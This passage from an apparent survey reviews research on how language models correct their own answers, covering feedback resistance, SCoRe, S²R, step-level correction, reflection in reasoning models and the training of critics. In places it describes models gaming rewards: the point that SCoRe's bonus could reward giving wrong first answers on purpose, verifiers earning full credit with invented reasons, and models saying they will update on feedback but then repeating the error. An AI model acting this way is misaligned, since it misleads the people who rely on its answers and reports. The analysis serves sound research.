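In *Feedback Friction*, OpenAI's o4-mini classified the problems that the two Claude solvers had not solved after ten rounds. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them, depending on the task, to what the paper calls feedback resistance, with 100% for both solvers on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked. Feedback resistance covers any failure to incorporate the feedback accurately, so it includes both solvers that kept their old answer and solvers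 that tried to follow the feedback but couldn't do the mathematics. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) distinguishes between repeating a mistake, damaging a part that was correct, and fixing the faulty step but making a new error later.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether confidence predicts resistance. They sampled 50 answers to a question, grouped them by final answer and calculated the semantic entropy

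$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the estimated probability of group $i$. If all the answers agree, $H$ is zero, and if two answers are equally likely, it is about 0.69. They measured improvement as the rise in accuracy divided by the largest possible rise. It was near zero for questions with the lowest entropy and between 0.4 and 0.8 for those with higher entropy, so the solvers hardly improved on the questions where they were most confident.

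Low entropy across the 50 samples is a useful warning sign of resistance to feedback, but it is a weaker explanation than it seems because the samples came after the solver had read its previous answer and the feedback. If the solver still gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, the feedback has already failed, and low entropy is partly another measure of that failure. Subject familiarity and the number of reasoning steps, two other possible explanations, showed little or no relationship with resistance.

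The solvers' statements did not reliably indicate whether they would correct an error. In more than 95% of cases they replied that they understood the feedback, and in more than 96% that they would update their view, even when they then repeated the error. Making sampling more random barely helped. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those already tried helped more, but this works by eliminating answers known to be wrong, and the solvers still fell short of the target.

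### Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits self-correction into two measures based on its results rather than its steps, and neither requires a written critique. The Critique Score, $CS$, is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, which is $f$ in the earlier formula for scoring revisions. The Confidence Level, $CL$, is the share of right answers that revision keeps, or $1-b$.

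The 11 models tested behaved very differently from one another. On GSM8K, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model kept 95.9% of its right answers but fixed only 5.6% of its wrong ones. Llama 3 8B kept 91.7% and fixed 44.9%, which raised its accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1%. Models from the same family tended to behave alike, perhaps because of similar training data.

Yang and colleagues then tried to improve both measures at once. They gave Llama 3 8B three review prompts and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B in four ways. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to answer questions. The other versions also put a first answer in the prompt and trained the model to give the right final answer. The table shows the results, in percent, on BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions. For the second and third prompts, the final accuracy is calculated from $CL$, $CS$ and the accuracy before revision.

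| | $CL$ | $CS$ | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: ask the question again | 86.0 | 29.8 | 62.3 → 64.8 |
| Prompt: encourage confidence | 96.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 → 63.2 |
| Prompt: encourage criticism | 54.6 | 62.3 | 62.3 → 57.5 |
| Fine-tuning: ordinary | 75.8 | 42.8 | 63.6 → 63.8 |
| Fine-tuning: right first answers only | 99.1 | 1.0 | 53.8 → 53.8 |
| Fine-tuning: wrong first answers only | 1.3 | 98.9 | 58.8 → 41.5 |
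| Fine-tuning: both kinds | 83.7 | 57.8 | 62.4 → 74.0 |

On a yes-or-no question, changing a wrong answer always fixes it. If a model changes its answers at random, its $CL$ and $CS$ will therefore add up to about 100, however often it changes them. The sum was 116 when Llama 3 simply answered again and 117 when the prompt encouraged criticism. The critical prompt made the model much more likely to change its answer, but hardly any better at choosing which answers to change.

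Models trained on only one kind of example learned a rule that ignores the question. The model that saw only right first answers almost always kept its answer, and the one that saw only wrong first answers almost always reversed it. The sum was about 100 in both cases. Training on both kinds of examples raised the sum to 141.5, so the model had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. It also had the highest final accuracy on GSM8K, 44.2% compared with 40.3% for ordinary fine-tuning, although its first answers were slightly worse. The trade-off therefore limits what prompts can do with a fixed ability to judge, but training can improve that ability.

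### Restating the task instead of criticizing the answer

A model that is bad at judging its own answers can instead revise them without judging them first. Rahmani and colleagues (2026) present one such method, Self-Thought, in *Beyond Output Critique*. The model reads the problem and its first answer, then writes a general description of the task that lists the variables and constraints and identifies the type of problem. It uses this description to write a new answer. In a variant, a weaker model receives a description that GPT-4o mini wrote while successfully correcting an answer to the same type of task.

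The table shows average accuracy in percent after one revision on five tasks: the Game of 24, word sorting, checkmate-in-one chess problems, and two years of AIME problems.

| | First answer | Self-Refine | Self-Thought | With GPT-4o mini's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 25 | 54 | – |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 36 | 51 | – |
| o3-mini | 73 | 70 | 78 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 61 | 72 | – |
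| Qwen2.5 7B | 11 | 11 | 22 | 28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 32 | 44 | 62 |

On the Game of 24, Self-Thought corrected 83% of GPT-4o mini's wrong answers and made 5% of its right answers wrong. The corresponding figures for Self-Refine were 18% and 63%. Since Self-Thought doesn't involve judging whether the first answer is right, the model probably kept its right answers by solving the same problems correctly again. Self-Thought was less reliable on chess, where o3-mini lost more than half of its right answers.

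These gains may have little to do with correction. With the borrowed description, Llama 3.3 70B solved every Game of 24 problem, up from 19% at first. A description that works for a whole set of problems probably contains a method for solving them, which could just as well go into the first prompt. Rahmani and colleagues tested this on the AIME problems, and using the instructions for the first answer worked less well. But each AIME set has only 30 problems, and the largest gains came on the other tasks.

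### Which step fails for which models and tasks

The smallest models are often limited by their ability to use a critique. In *FinLFQA* (2025), a test of long answers to financial questions, Llama 3.2 3B improved with feedback from a 70-billion-parameter model, but the 1-billion-parameter version did not. When Samanta and colleagues let models reread their own notes on what had gone wrong, the gain from correction nearly doubled for OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, while smaller models struggled to use the notes.

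For larger models on problems of moderate difficulty, judging whether an answer is right seems to be the weakest step. Without the answer key, Samanta and colleagues' models flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and approved 74.9% of right ones. The whole process fixed 10.8% of initially wrong answers and broke 3.9% of initially right ones. At these rates, the process would lower accuracy for any model that starts above about 73%. The models also approved a smaller share of right answers in later rounds, partly because approved answers leave the loop and the right answers that remain are ones the models have already rejected.

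On hard problems, repair can fail even when the verdict and the explanation are good, as the AIME results in *Feedback Friction* show. Errors are easier to find in programming, because failed tests reliably show that something is wrong and often hint at where. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) gave four models error messages and failed tests for 32 problems chosen because models had often failed them. All four improved, but the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini improved more steadily than DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini. Given how the problems were chosen, some of the improvement would probably have come from trying again without feedback. The difference between the models still suggests that once tests supply the verdict, the ability to solve the problem determines how much a model can repair.

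## Training a model to revise its answers

Training can make a model's revised answers more accurate by teaching it to write better first answers, judge more accurately which answers to change, or use more tokens on each problem. Rewarding the final answer encourages all three, so a higher score after training doesn't by itself show that the model has learned to correct its mistakes.

### Imitating corrections

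The simplest approach is supervised fine-tuning on examples in which a right answer follows a wrong one. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried two versions with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In both, the model answered a problem, was told that its solution might contain an error, and rewrote it. STaR trained the model only on its own transcripts in which the second answer corrected the first. Pair-SFT trained it on constructed examples, each with a wrong answer followed by a right answer to the same problem. The researchers also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. The table shows the results as percentages of the 500 problems in MATH-500.

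| | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every STaR example ends with a changed answer, and the trained model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than the original model did. Yang and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model only on wrong first answers. Adding right-to-right examples to the STaR data nearly stopped this, but it also halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. With the same addition, the Pair-SFT model made no changes that affected correctness. Kumar and colleagues compared the first and second answers and found that the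 fine-tuned models often repeated the first with little or no editing. Copying is easy to learn from examples in which a right answer stays right, and it never makes a right answer wrong.

A fixed collection of mistakes also stops matching the mistakes the model makes, because fine-tuning changes its first answers. As training went on, the Pair-SFT model corrected more of the original model's first answers but fewer of its own current ones.

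The same thing happened in programming with another model's mistakes. After Pair-SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, up from 47.3%. But when it revised its own programs for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it fixed only about 10% of the wrong ones, down from 17% before training. Tsui's fine-tuning on 5,306 reasoning traces greatly improved correction, but Tsui measured this on errors written by other models or an experimenter.

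### SCoRe: rewarding the second answer

In reinforcement learning, a model practices revising first answers it has just written, so it trains on the mistakes it currently makes. It can still learn to copy its first answer. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved together and the difference between them hardly changed. A model can earn the full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it, and nothing in the training problems favors learning to correct mistakes instead.

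Their method, SCoRe, tries to prevent this in two stages. The first stage rewards the second answer while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model. It maximizes the average of

$$r(y_2) - \beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)\right)$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers and $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Since the first answers can't improve much, the model can earn more only by making its second answers different from them. The second stage trains both answers together. Apart from a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, it maximizes the average of

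$$r(y_1) + r(y_2) + \alpha\left(r(y_2) - r(y_1)\right)$$

The last term adds a bonus when the model changes a wrong answer to a right one and a penalty when it changes a right answer to a wrong one. If $\alpha$ is 2, the reward is 2 for two right answers, 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, 0 for two wrong answers, and −1 for a right answer followed by a wrong one.

Whenever $\alpha$ is above 1, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more than two right answers, so a model could increase its reward by giving wrong first answers to problems it can solve. This doesn't seem to have happened on MATH-500, where 60.0% of first answers were right both with the bonus and without it. The next table shows this result and those for the other variants they tested, in percent.

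| | First answer right | Second answer right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| SCoRe with STaR as the second stage | 56.2 | 58.4 | +2.2 |
| Reward for a single answer | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points. Revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points without SCoRe and raised it by 4.4 points with it. Of the improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. On HumanEval, by contrast, most of the improvement came from fixing more errors. Revision there added 12.2 points instead of 3.0, although first-answer accuracy fell slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%.

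The least favorable comparison for SCoRe is in the last row of the table, where ordinary reinforcement learning for a single answer reached 61.8% on MATH-500. SCoRe scored 2.6 points higher, but it needed a second answer to do so. The evidence for its individual parts is also weak. Without the first stage, it solved 15 fewer of the 500 problems, and without the bonus, it solved nine fewer.

Kumar and colleagues checked whether the extra computation could explain the gain. Generating 32 independent solutions per problem and voting among them raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 solutions and revising each one raised it by 10.5 points, so for this model, revisions helped more than additional independent attempts.

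SCoRe was an important result in 2024 because intrinsic self-correction had rarely worked before, but it doesn't train the model to critique its answers. In one example, the trained model had to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. It multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. In its second answer, it replaced the 8 with 1 before multiplying, got 24, and correctly gave 3, without ever stating what had been wrong.

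### S²R: alternating between solving and checking

SCoRe depends on a second prompt, whereas *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to check and revise within a single response. The model writes a solution and then a check that ends in a verdict. If the verdict is "incorrect", the model must write another solution, and if the verdict is "correct", the response ends.

The training starts with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 to 5,000 examples, each with one to four solutions. The wrong solutions come from the model being trained, and harder problems get longer examples. The model learns to imitate only the checks and the final, correct solution, so it doesn't learn to reproduce the mistakes.

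Ma and colleagues compared two ways for a model to check an answer. Existing models usually solve the problem again, even when told not to. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B checked this way, it accepted 91.2% of correct first solutions but also 43.3% of wrong ones. When it examined the answer without solving the problem again, it accepted 82.8% of correct solutions and 32.0% of wrong ones. Ma and colleagues chose the second method because it was less biased toward acceptance, although it was less accurate overall.

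The model is then trained with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems. In one version, the whole response gets a reward of 1 if its last solution is right and −1 if it is wrong. In the other, the model gets a separate reward for each right solution and each accurate verdict, so this version partly trains critique itself. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on seven sets of mathematics problems.

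| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.6 | 35.3 | 35.6 |
| Imitating ordinary worked solutions | 22.7 | 30.8 | 42.1 |
| Imitating a reasoning model | 39.5 | 42.0 | 58.4 |
| S²R, fine-tuning only | 36.7 | 42.4 | 59.3 |
| S²R, reward for the last solution | 40.3 | 44.1 | 62.4 |
| S²R, reward for each solution and verdict | 38.2 | 44.2 | 62.0 |

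The large improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B probably has little to do with self-correction. It is a base model, not yet trained to follow instructions, and its developers' instruction-tuned version averages 59.9%. The same fine-tuning hardly helped Llama, which already followed instructions. Models given full S²R training scored between 1 and 4 points higher than models trained to imitate a reasoning model.

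Another group used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL from the same base model as S²R, but without S²R's explicit checks. It scored 82.4% on MATH-500, compared with 84.4% for S²R. The training data also differed, so we can't confidently attribute the two-point difference to the checks.

Ma and colleagues also measured detection and revision directly. With either reward, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B judged solutions more accurately, corrected more of its wrong first solutions and changed fewer correct ones to wrong ones. Better detection therefore accounts for part of the gain from reinforcement learning, but the final scores don't show how much of that gain came from better first solutions.

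### Correcting one step at a time

S²R lets a model finish a wrong solution before checking it. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes SFS-DPO, a method that trains models to stop and correct errors earlier. Each step in a response is an ordinary solution step, a signal that the previous step was wrong, or a corrected version of that step.

The method uses pairs of texts and makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one. The first stage, taken from an earlier method called Step-DPO, contains no corrections. After a correct partial solution, the model learns to prefer a right next step over a wrong one. In the second stage, the partial solution already ends in a wrong step, and training minimizes the average of

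$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(c \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid h)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid h)}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the problem and the partial solution, $c$ is an error signal followed by the corrected step, $s$ is the step that would follow if the error went unnoticed, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model's preference for $c$ over $s$ grows relative to that of a frozen reference copy. The error signals are stock phrases such as "Wait, something seems off". In a variant, GPT-4o adds an explanation of the error.

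The researchers trained seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the same 8,416 second-stage examples. The table shows the average change in accuracy in percentage points, calculated from each model's results. The last two columns show results on Chinese college entrance problems and undergraduate science problems, which the training data didn't cover.

| | MATH | GSM8K | GaoKao 2023 | OCW Courses |
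|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO (first stage alone) | +0.9 | +0.3 | +3.0 | +1.3 |
| SFS-DPO | +1.1 | +0.7 | +3.8 | +3.8 |
| SFS-DPO with explanations | +1.4 | +0.9 | +4.0 | +4.2 |

Most of the gain on MATH came from the first stage, which teaches a model to write better steps. Correction training added more on the science problems, but there are only 272 of them. Without the first stage, correction training didn't help a fine-tuned Qwen2 7B model. Its accuracy on MATH went from 53.9% to 53.1%, compared with 55.6% after both stages.

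Detecting more errors didn't make models more accurate in a comparison based on Llama-3.1-8B. A model trained with S²R flagged 54.6% of wrong steps and solved 48.7% of the MATH problems, while the SFS-DPO model flagged only 33.2% of wrong steps but solved 51.0% of the problems. A model that flags many errors may also raise many false alarms. The comparison describes S²R as a fine-tuning method, so it may have left out S²R's reinforcement learning stage.

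In one example, a model trained to correct itself fixed a wrong answer but first misidentified the error. The problem asks what percentage of each eight-hour day a custodian spends cleaning if 80 classrooms must be cleaned in five days, at 15 minutes each. The trained model divided the total of 20 hours by eight, got 250%, and flagged this as impossible. It first attributed the error to the multiplication by 100, then accounted for the five days and reached the right answer, 50%. Without correction training, the same model also flagged 250% as impossible but kept repeating the calculation.

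### Rechecking that emerges from final-answer rewards

Rechecking also emerged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which earned rewards only for right answers in the proper format. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that during training the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

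In the best-known example, an intermediate version of the model was working on a problem about the equation $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$. It squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree equation. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation, with the same first step of squaring both sides.

These observations don't show that the checking improved the answers. Longer responses contain more of most words, and the developers doubled the maximum response length at about step 8,200, close to when "wait" became more frequent, so the higher limit may explain some of that increase.

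### How often rechecking changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what happens after a reasoning model reaches its first answer. They collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Another language model marked each candidate answer in the responses, and human reviewers agreed with 94% of the marks they checked. The researchers counted the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection.

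More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged or replaced one right answer with another. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easier problems, whereas the models that Ma and colleagues trained made more attempts on harder ones.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. To test the model without reflection, Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning as soon as a small detector found a candidate answer. This saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Letting the model continue therefore reduced its error rate by about a fifth, from 19.1% to 15.3%. Some of the accuracy loss may be due to the detector stopping the model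 in the wrong place. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the five sets for this model, accuracy fell by 5.8 points.

Their definition also excludes any check before the first candidate answer. If a model corrects an error partway through its reasoning, the benefit counts toward the first answer. A model may also recover from an error without writing that it has done so, as some of Phan and colleagues' models did with injected errors.

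Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, reached a more negative conclusion. They tested five reasoning models on AIME 2025 and a set of graduate-level science questions, and compared the first complete solution in each response with the later ones. Excluding cases where both were right, later solutions changed a right answer to a wrong one in 13.0% to 21.2% of cases and a wrong answer to a right one in only 0.9% to 7.1%.

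The two studies disagree even about the same model and problems. On AIME 2025, Jiang, Dong and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's later solutions hurt almost three times as often as they helped, but Kang and colleagues found that the model did worse when they cut its reasoning short. The studies divide responses differently, and a wrong later solution does no harm if the model still gives its earlier answer at the end. Kang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about final answers because it measures them directly.

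*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) could reconcile some of these findings. When a model reflected explicitly over several rounds on AIME 2025, its chance of success rose sharply in some runs and stayed the same or fell in others. A small average effect can therefore include a few valuable corrections.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, followed changes of strategy during training itself. They used reinforcement learning to train three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and collected over a million responses to mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o judged whether the model had changed its approach partway through. It had done so in about 6.3% of responses, no more often late in training than early on, and these responses were usually less accurate than the rest.

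A model is more likely to change its approach when the first one is failing, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that changing strategy was a mistake. The training was also brief and had modest effects. The smallest model went from 31% to 35% on MATH-500 and solved practically none of the puzzles before or after. The results therefore don't rule out useful rechecking in a model like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which gained 62 points on AIME.

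Reconsidering helped when an outside signal triggered it. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured how uncertain the model had been about each token and asked it to reconsider when uncertainty was high. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.41 points. The extra attempt alone could explain the improvement. Answers given with high uncertainty are also often wrong, so changing them is less likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

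### Checks that don't affect the answer

A model can write a self-check without using it to reach its answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* by slightly changing the numbers in a model's reasoning. In one example, they altered the earlier steps but left a correct self-check in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered steps. In another, the model followed the self-check and gave the right answer.

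They scored each step by its effect on the model's confidence in its original final answer:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the difference in confidence between keeping the step and changing its numbers. The researchers measured it once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too. They call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH problems, about 35% of the steps written by Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 were decorative, as were nearly 60% of those by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Most decorative steps were calculations, but some were self-checks.

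The test records the model's answer immediately after the step, so it misses checks that help by leading the model into a new line of reasoning. A low score can also mean the step was redundant. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of another model's steps and found that that model kept most of its accuracy.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues looked for empty corrections more directly by inserting a prompt that pointed out an early error. When the prompt came during Qwen3-8B's first solution, the model fixed the error 67.1% of the time. In 32.4% of cases, it changed the wording but kept reasoning from the same mistake. When the prompt came during later solutions, 64.2% of responses were empty corrections of this kind and 31.1% were refusals, leaving under 5% that were real corrections. The timing of a check may therefore matter a great deal, although by the later solutions the model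 had also built much more reasoning on the error.

### What models learn from examples with more reflection

Kang and colleagues investigated why training on long, reflective responses works so well if reflection seldom changes an answer. They took successful responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B and cut them off after the first candidate answer, after the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version of the data. Each version had 28 million tokens, so those with more reflection covered fewer problems.

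Training on six candidate answers instead of one raised final accuracy by 4.05 points in the runs that used Qwen3-8B's responses. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points and later corrections for 0.3. The models used about as many tokens as before to reach their first answer, so extra computation at that stage doesn't explain the gain. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective examples show several ways to solve the same problem.

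They then examined two open models before and after reinforcement learning on final answers and found a similar split. The table compares these results with SCoRe's, in percentage points.

| | Change in first-answer accuracy | Change in the gain from revision |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with more reflection | +3.75 | +0.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7B model | +7.7 | +0.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, 32B model | +4.6 | +0.3 |
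| SCoRe, MATH-500 | +7.4 | +15.6 |
| SCoRe, HumanEval | −1.3 | +9.2 |

SCoRe stands out partly because it explicitly rewards improvement between two answers. Its starting model also became much less accurate on MATH-500 when asked to revise, so there was more to gain. The two reasoning models had already learned to reflect before reinforcement learning began.

Studies can also be designed so that better first answers don't explain a gain. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BiVerify*, did no training and gave almost all the methods they compared the same first solution to each problem. Their method checks an answer against the conditions of the problem and then checks the reasoning that led to it, with the help of mathematical software. Its average accuracy on 170 competition problems was 13.5 points higher than that of the best existing method they tested. This gain must come from the checking,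 the software or the additional computation.

Finally, Kang and colleagues tested whether examples of successful correction teach models to correct. For each of about 6,000 problems, they prepared two responses by Qwen3-8B, one that fixed a wrong candidate answer and one whose candidate answers were all right. They varied the share of problems for which the training data included the correction, from none to all. This had no clear effect on the chance that the candidate answer after a wrong one was right, which stayed between 5% and 6% for Llama and around 4% for Qwen. The mistakes in these examples were Qwen3-8B's, so the trained models may have had the same difficulty as the models Kumar and colleagues trained on a fixed set of errors.

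## Training a model to write accurate critiques

A model rewarded only for correct final answers can earn the reward without describing its mistakes correctly, so researchers who want to train critique itself need a way to grade it. They have used human ratings, whether the revision succeeded, expert scores, reference solutions and the model's own verdicts. Each of these methods can give some bad critiques a good grade.

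### Human ratings and inserted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to find faults in programs written by ChatGPT. People struggle to rate such critiques because they may not know whether an obscure complaint is justified or whether the critique missed something worse. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the programs and describe each one as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one based on their own bug descriptions. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these judgments, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well with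 it.

CriticGPT caught more of the bugs that contractors had inserted into programs than other contractors did, even though these reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had made. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse on both kinds of bug. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because raters agreed less when they had no known bug to look for.

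A critique that lists more faults is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include an invented or trivial one. CriticGPT invented fewer faults than ChatGPT but many more than people did. To control this tradeoff, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total of reward-model score plus a bonus for each passage it criticized. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques caught more bugs but made more false claims. They don't know which balance would be best for training other models. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, often by deleting comments, the edited versions were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented faults.

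The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples, mostly unrelated to programming, that one person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who read its critique found a serious fault in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers found a serious fault in only 6% of answers rated flawless. The difference combines two effects, because the critic selected which answers to review and its critiques pointed to possible faults.

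### Rewarding the revision

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CTRL, a method for training a critic without human ratings. The critic reads a programming problem and a program, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. A separate model revises the program, and the critic receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its tests. Both models start as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, but training changes only the critic.

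At first, few critiques led to a successful revision, so the researchers began with supervised fine-tuning. They showed the model the test results while it wrote critiques, then trained it to write the same critiques without seeing the results. The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The first three columns are percentages of all programs, and the verdict score is the average of the F1 scores for passing and failing programs.

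| | Pass after one revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Verdict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.88 | – | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 61.2 |
| Critic after fine-tuning | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 | 68.6 |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 | 69.1 |
| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 | – |

Fine-tuning made the critic's verdicts much more accurate but did not change the pass rate, because the critic also led the other model to break more working programs. Reinforcement learning then raised the pass rate by 3.4 points but hardly changed the verdict score. A critic can therefore become more useful without getting much better at telling right programs from wrong ones. After both stages, the critic helped as much as an untrained critic that could read the test results.

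The pass rate reached 16.24% with five rounds of critique and revision. The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one it trained with. GPT-4o's pass rate on CodeContests rose from 20.61% to 25.45% after five rounds with the critic, but stayed at 20.61% when GPT-4o used its own critiques. The results were weaker on LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, where GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic (35.54%) than with the trained one (34.11%).

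As with RealCritic's scores, a successful revision doesn't show that the critique was accurate. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a stricter reward, which a critique earns only if it identifies a real weakness, the revising model follows the advice and the answer improves in the respect that the critique addressed. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) reduces the role of luck by sampling several revisions for each critique and basing the reward on how many are right. *Critique-RL* (2025) first trains the critic to give correct verdicts, then rewards it for helpful critiques while a further term keeps its verdicts accurate.

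### Rewarding the score and checking the reasons

Mathematical proofs have neither a final number to compare nor tests to run. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs, had a model write the proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0. The verifier learned to write a summary of a proof's faults followed by a score of its own. If it used the required format, its reward was

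$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ the expert's.

Like other rewards for verdicts, this one doesn't depend on the reasons given. If a proof deserves 0 because its third step is invalid, a verifier can score it 0, identify the valid fifth step as the error, and still receive the full reward.

Researchers can narrow this gap by also rewarding the verifier for identifying the location or type of error. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a proof verifier to label every step, and calculates the reward from its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect steps. For code, *ExecuCritic* (2026) uses records of program runs to train a critic to predict whether a program passed and, if it failed, the type of failure, such as a syntax error or a timeout. Another term trains the critic to score a passing program above a failing one, which prevents it from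 giving almost every program the same score.

Shao and colleagues instead trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the critique. Mathematicians graded the verifier's critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades. The verifier's new reward was the product

$$R = R_{\text{score}} \cdot m$$

where $m$ is the meta-verifier's grade. Under the grading rules, $m$ is 0 if all the reported faults are invented or wrongly explained and 0.5 if only some of them are. A critique with the right score and nothing but invented faults now earns nothing.

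After this change, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier graded that quality, and the verifier had trained to get high grades from it, so the grades would probably have risen somewhat even if the critiques had not otherwise improved. An expert comparison of critiques from before and after the change would be stronger evidence.

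The rules also penalize invented faults more heavily than missed ones. If a critique reports no faults, the meta-verifier should accept its analysis as reasonable, even when the proof contains obvious errors, so only the score reward penalizes the omission. For a proof that deserves 0.5, a verifier that finds nothing and gives a score of 1 earns 0.5, whereas one that gives the right score for entirely invented reasons earns 0. A critique that finds one of two serious errors and gives the right score can earn the full reward. The 0.96 therefore mainly measures whether the reported faults are real.

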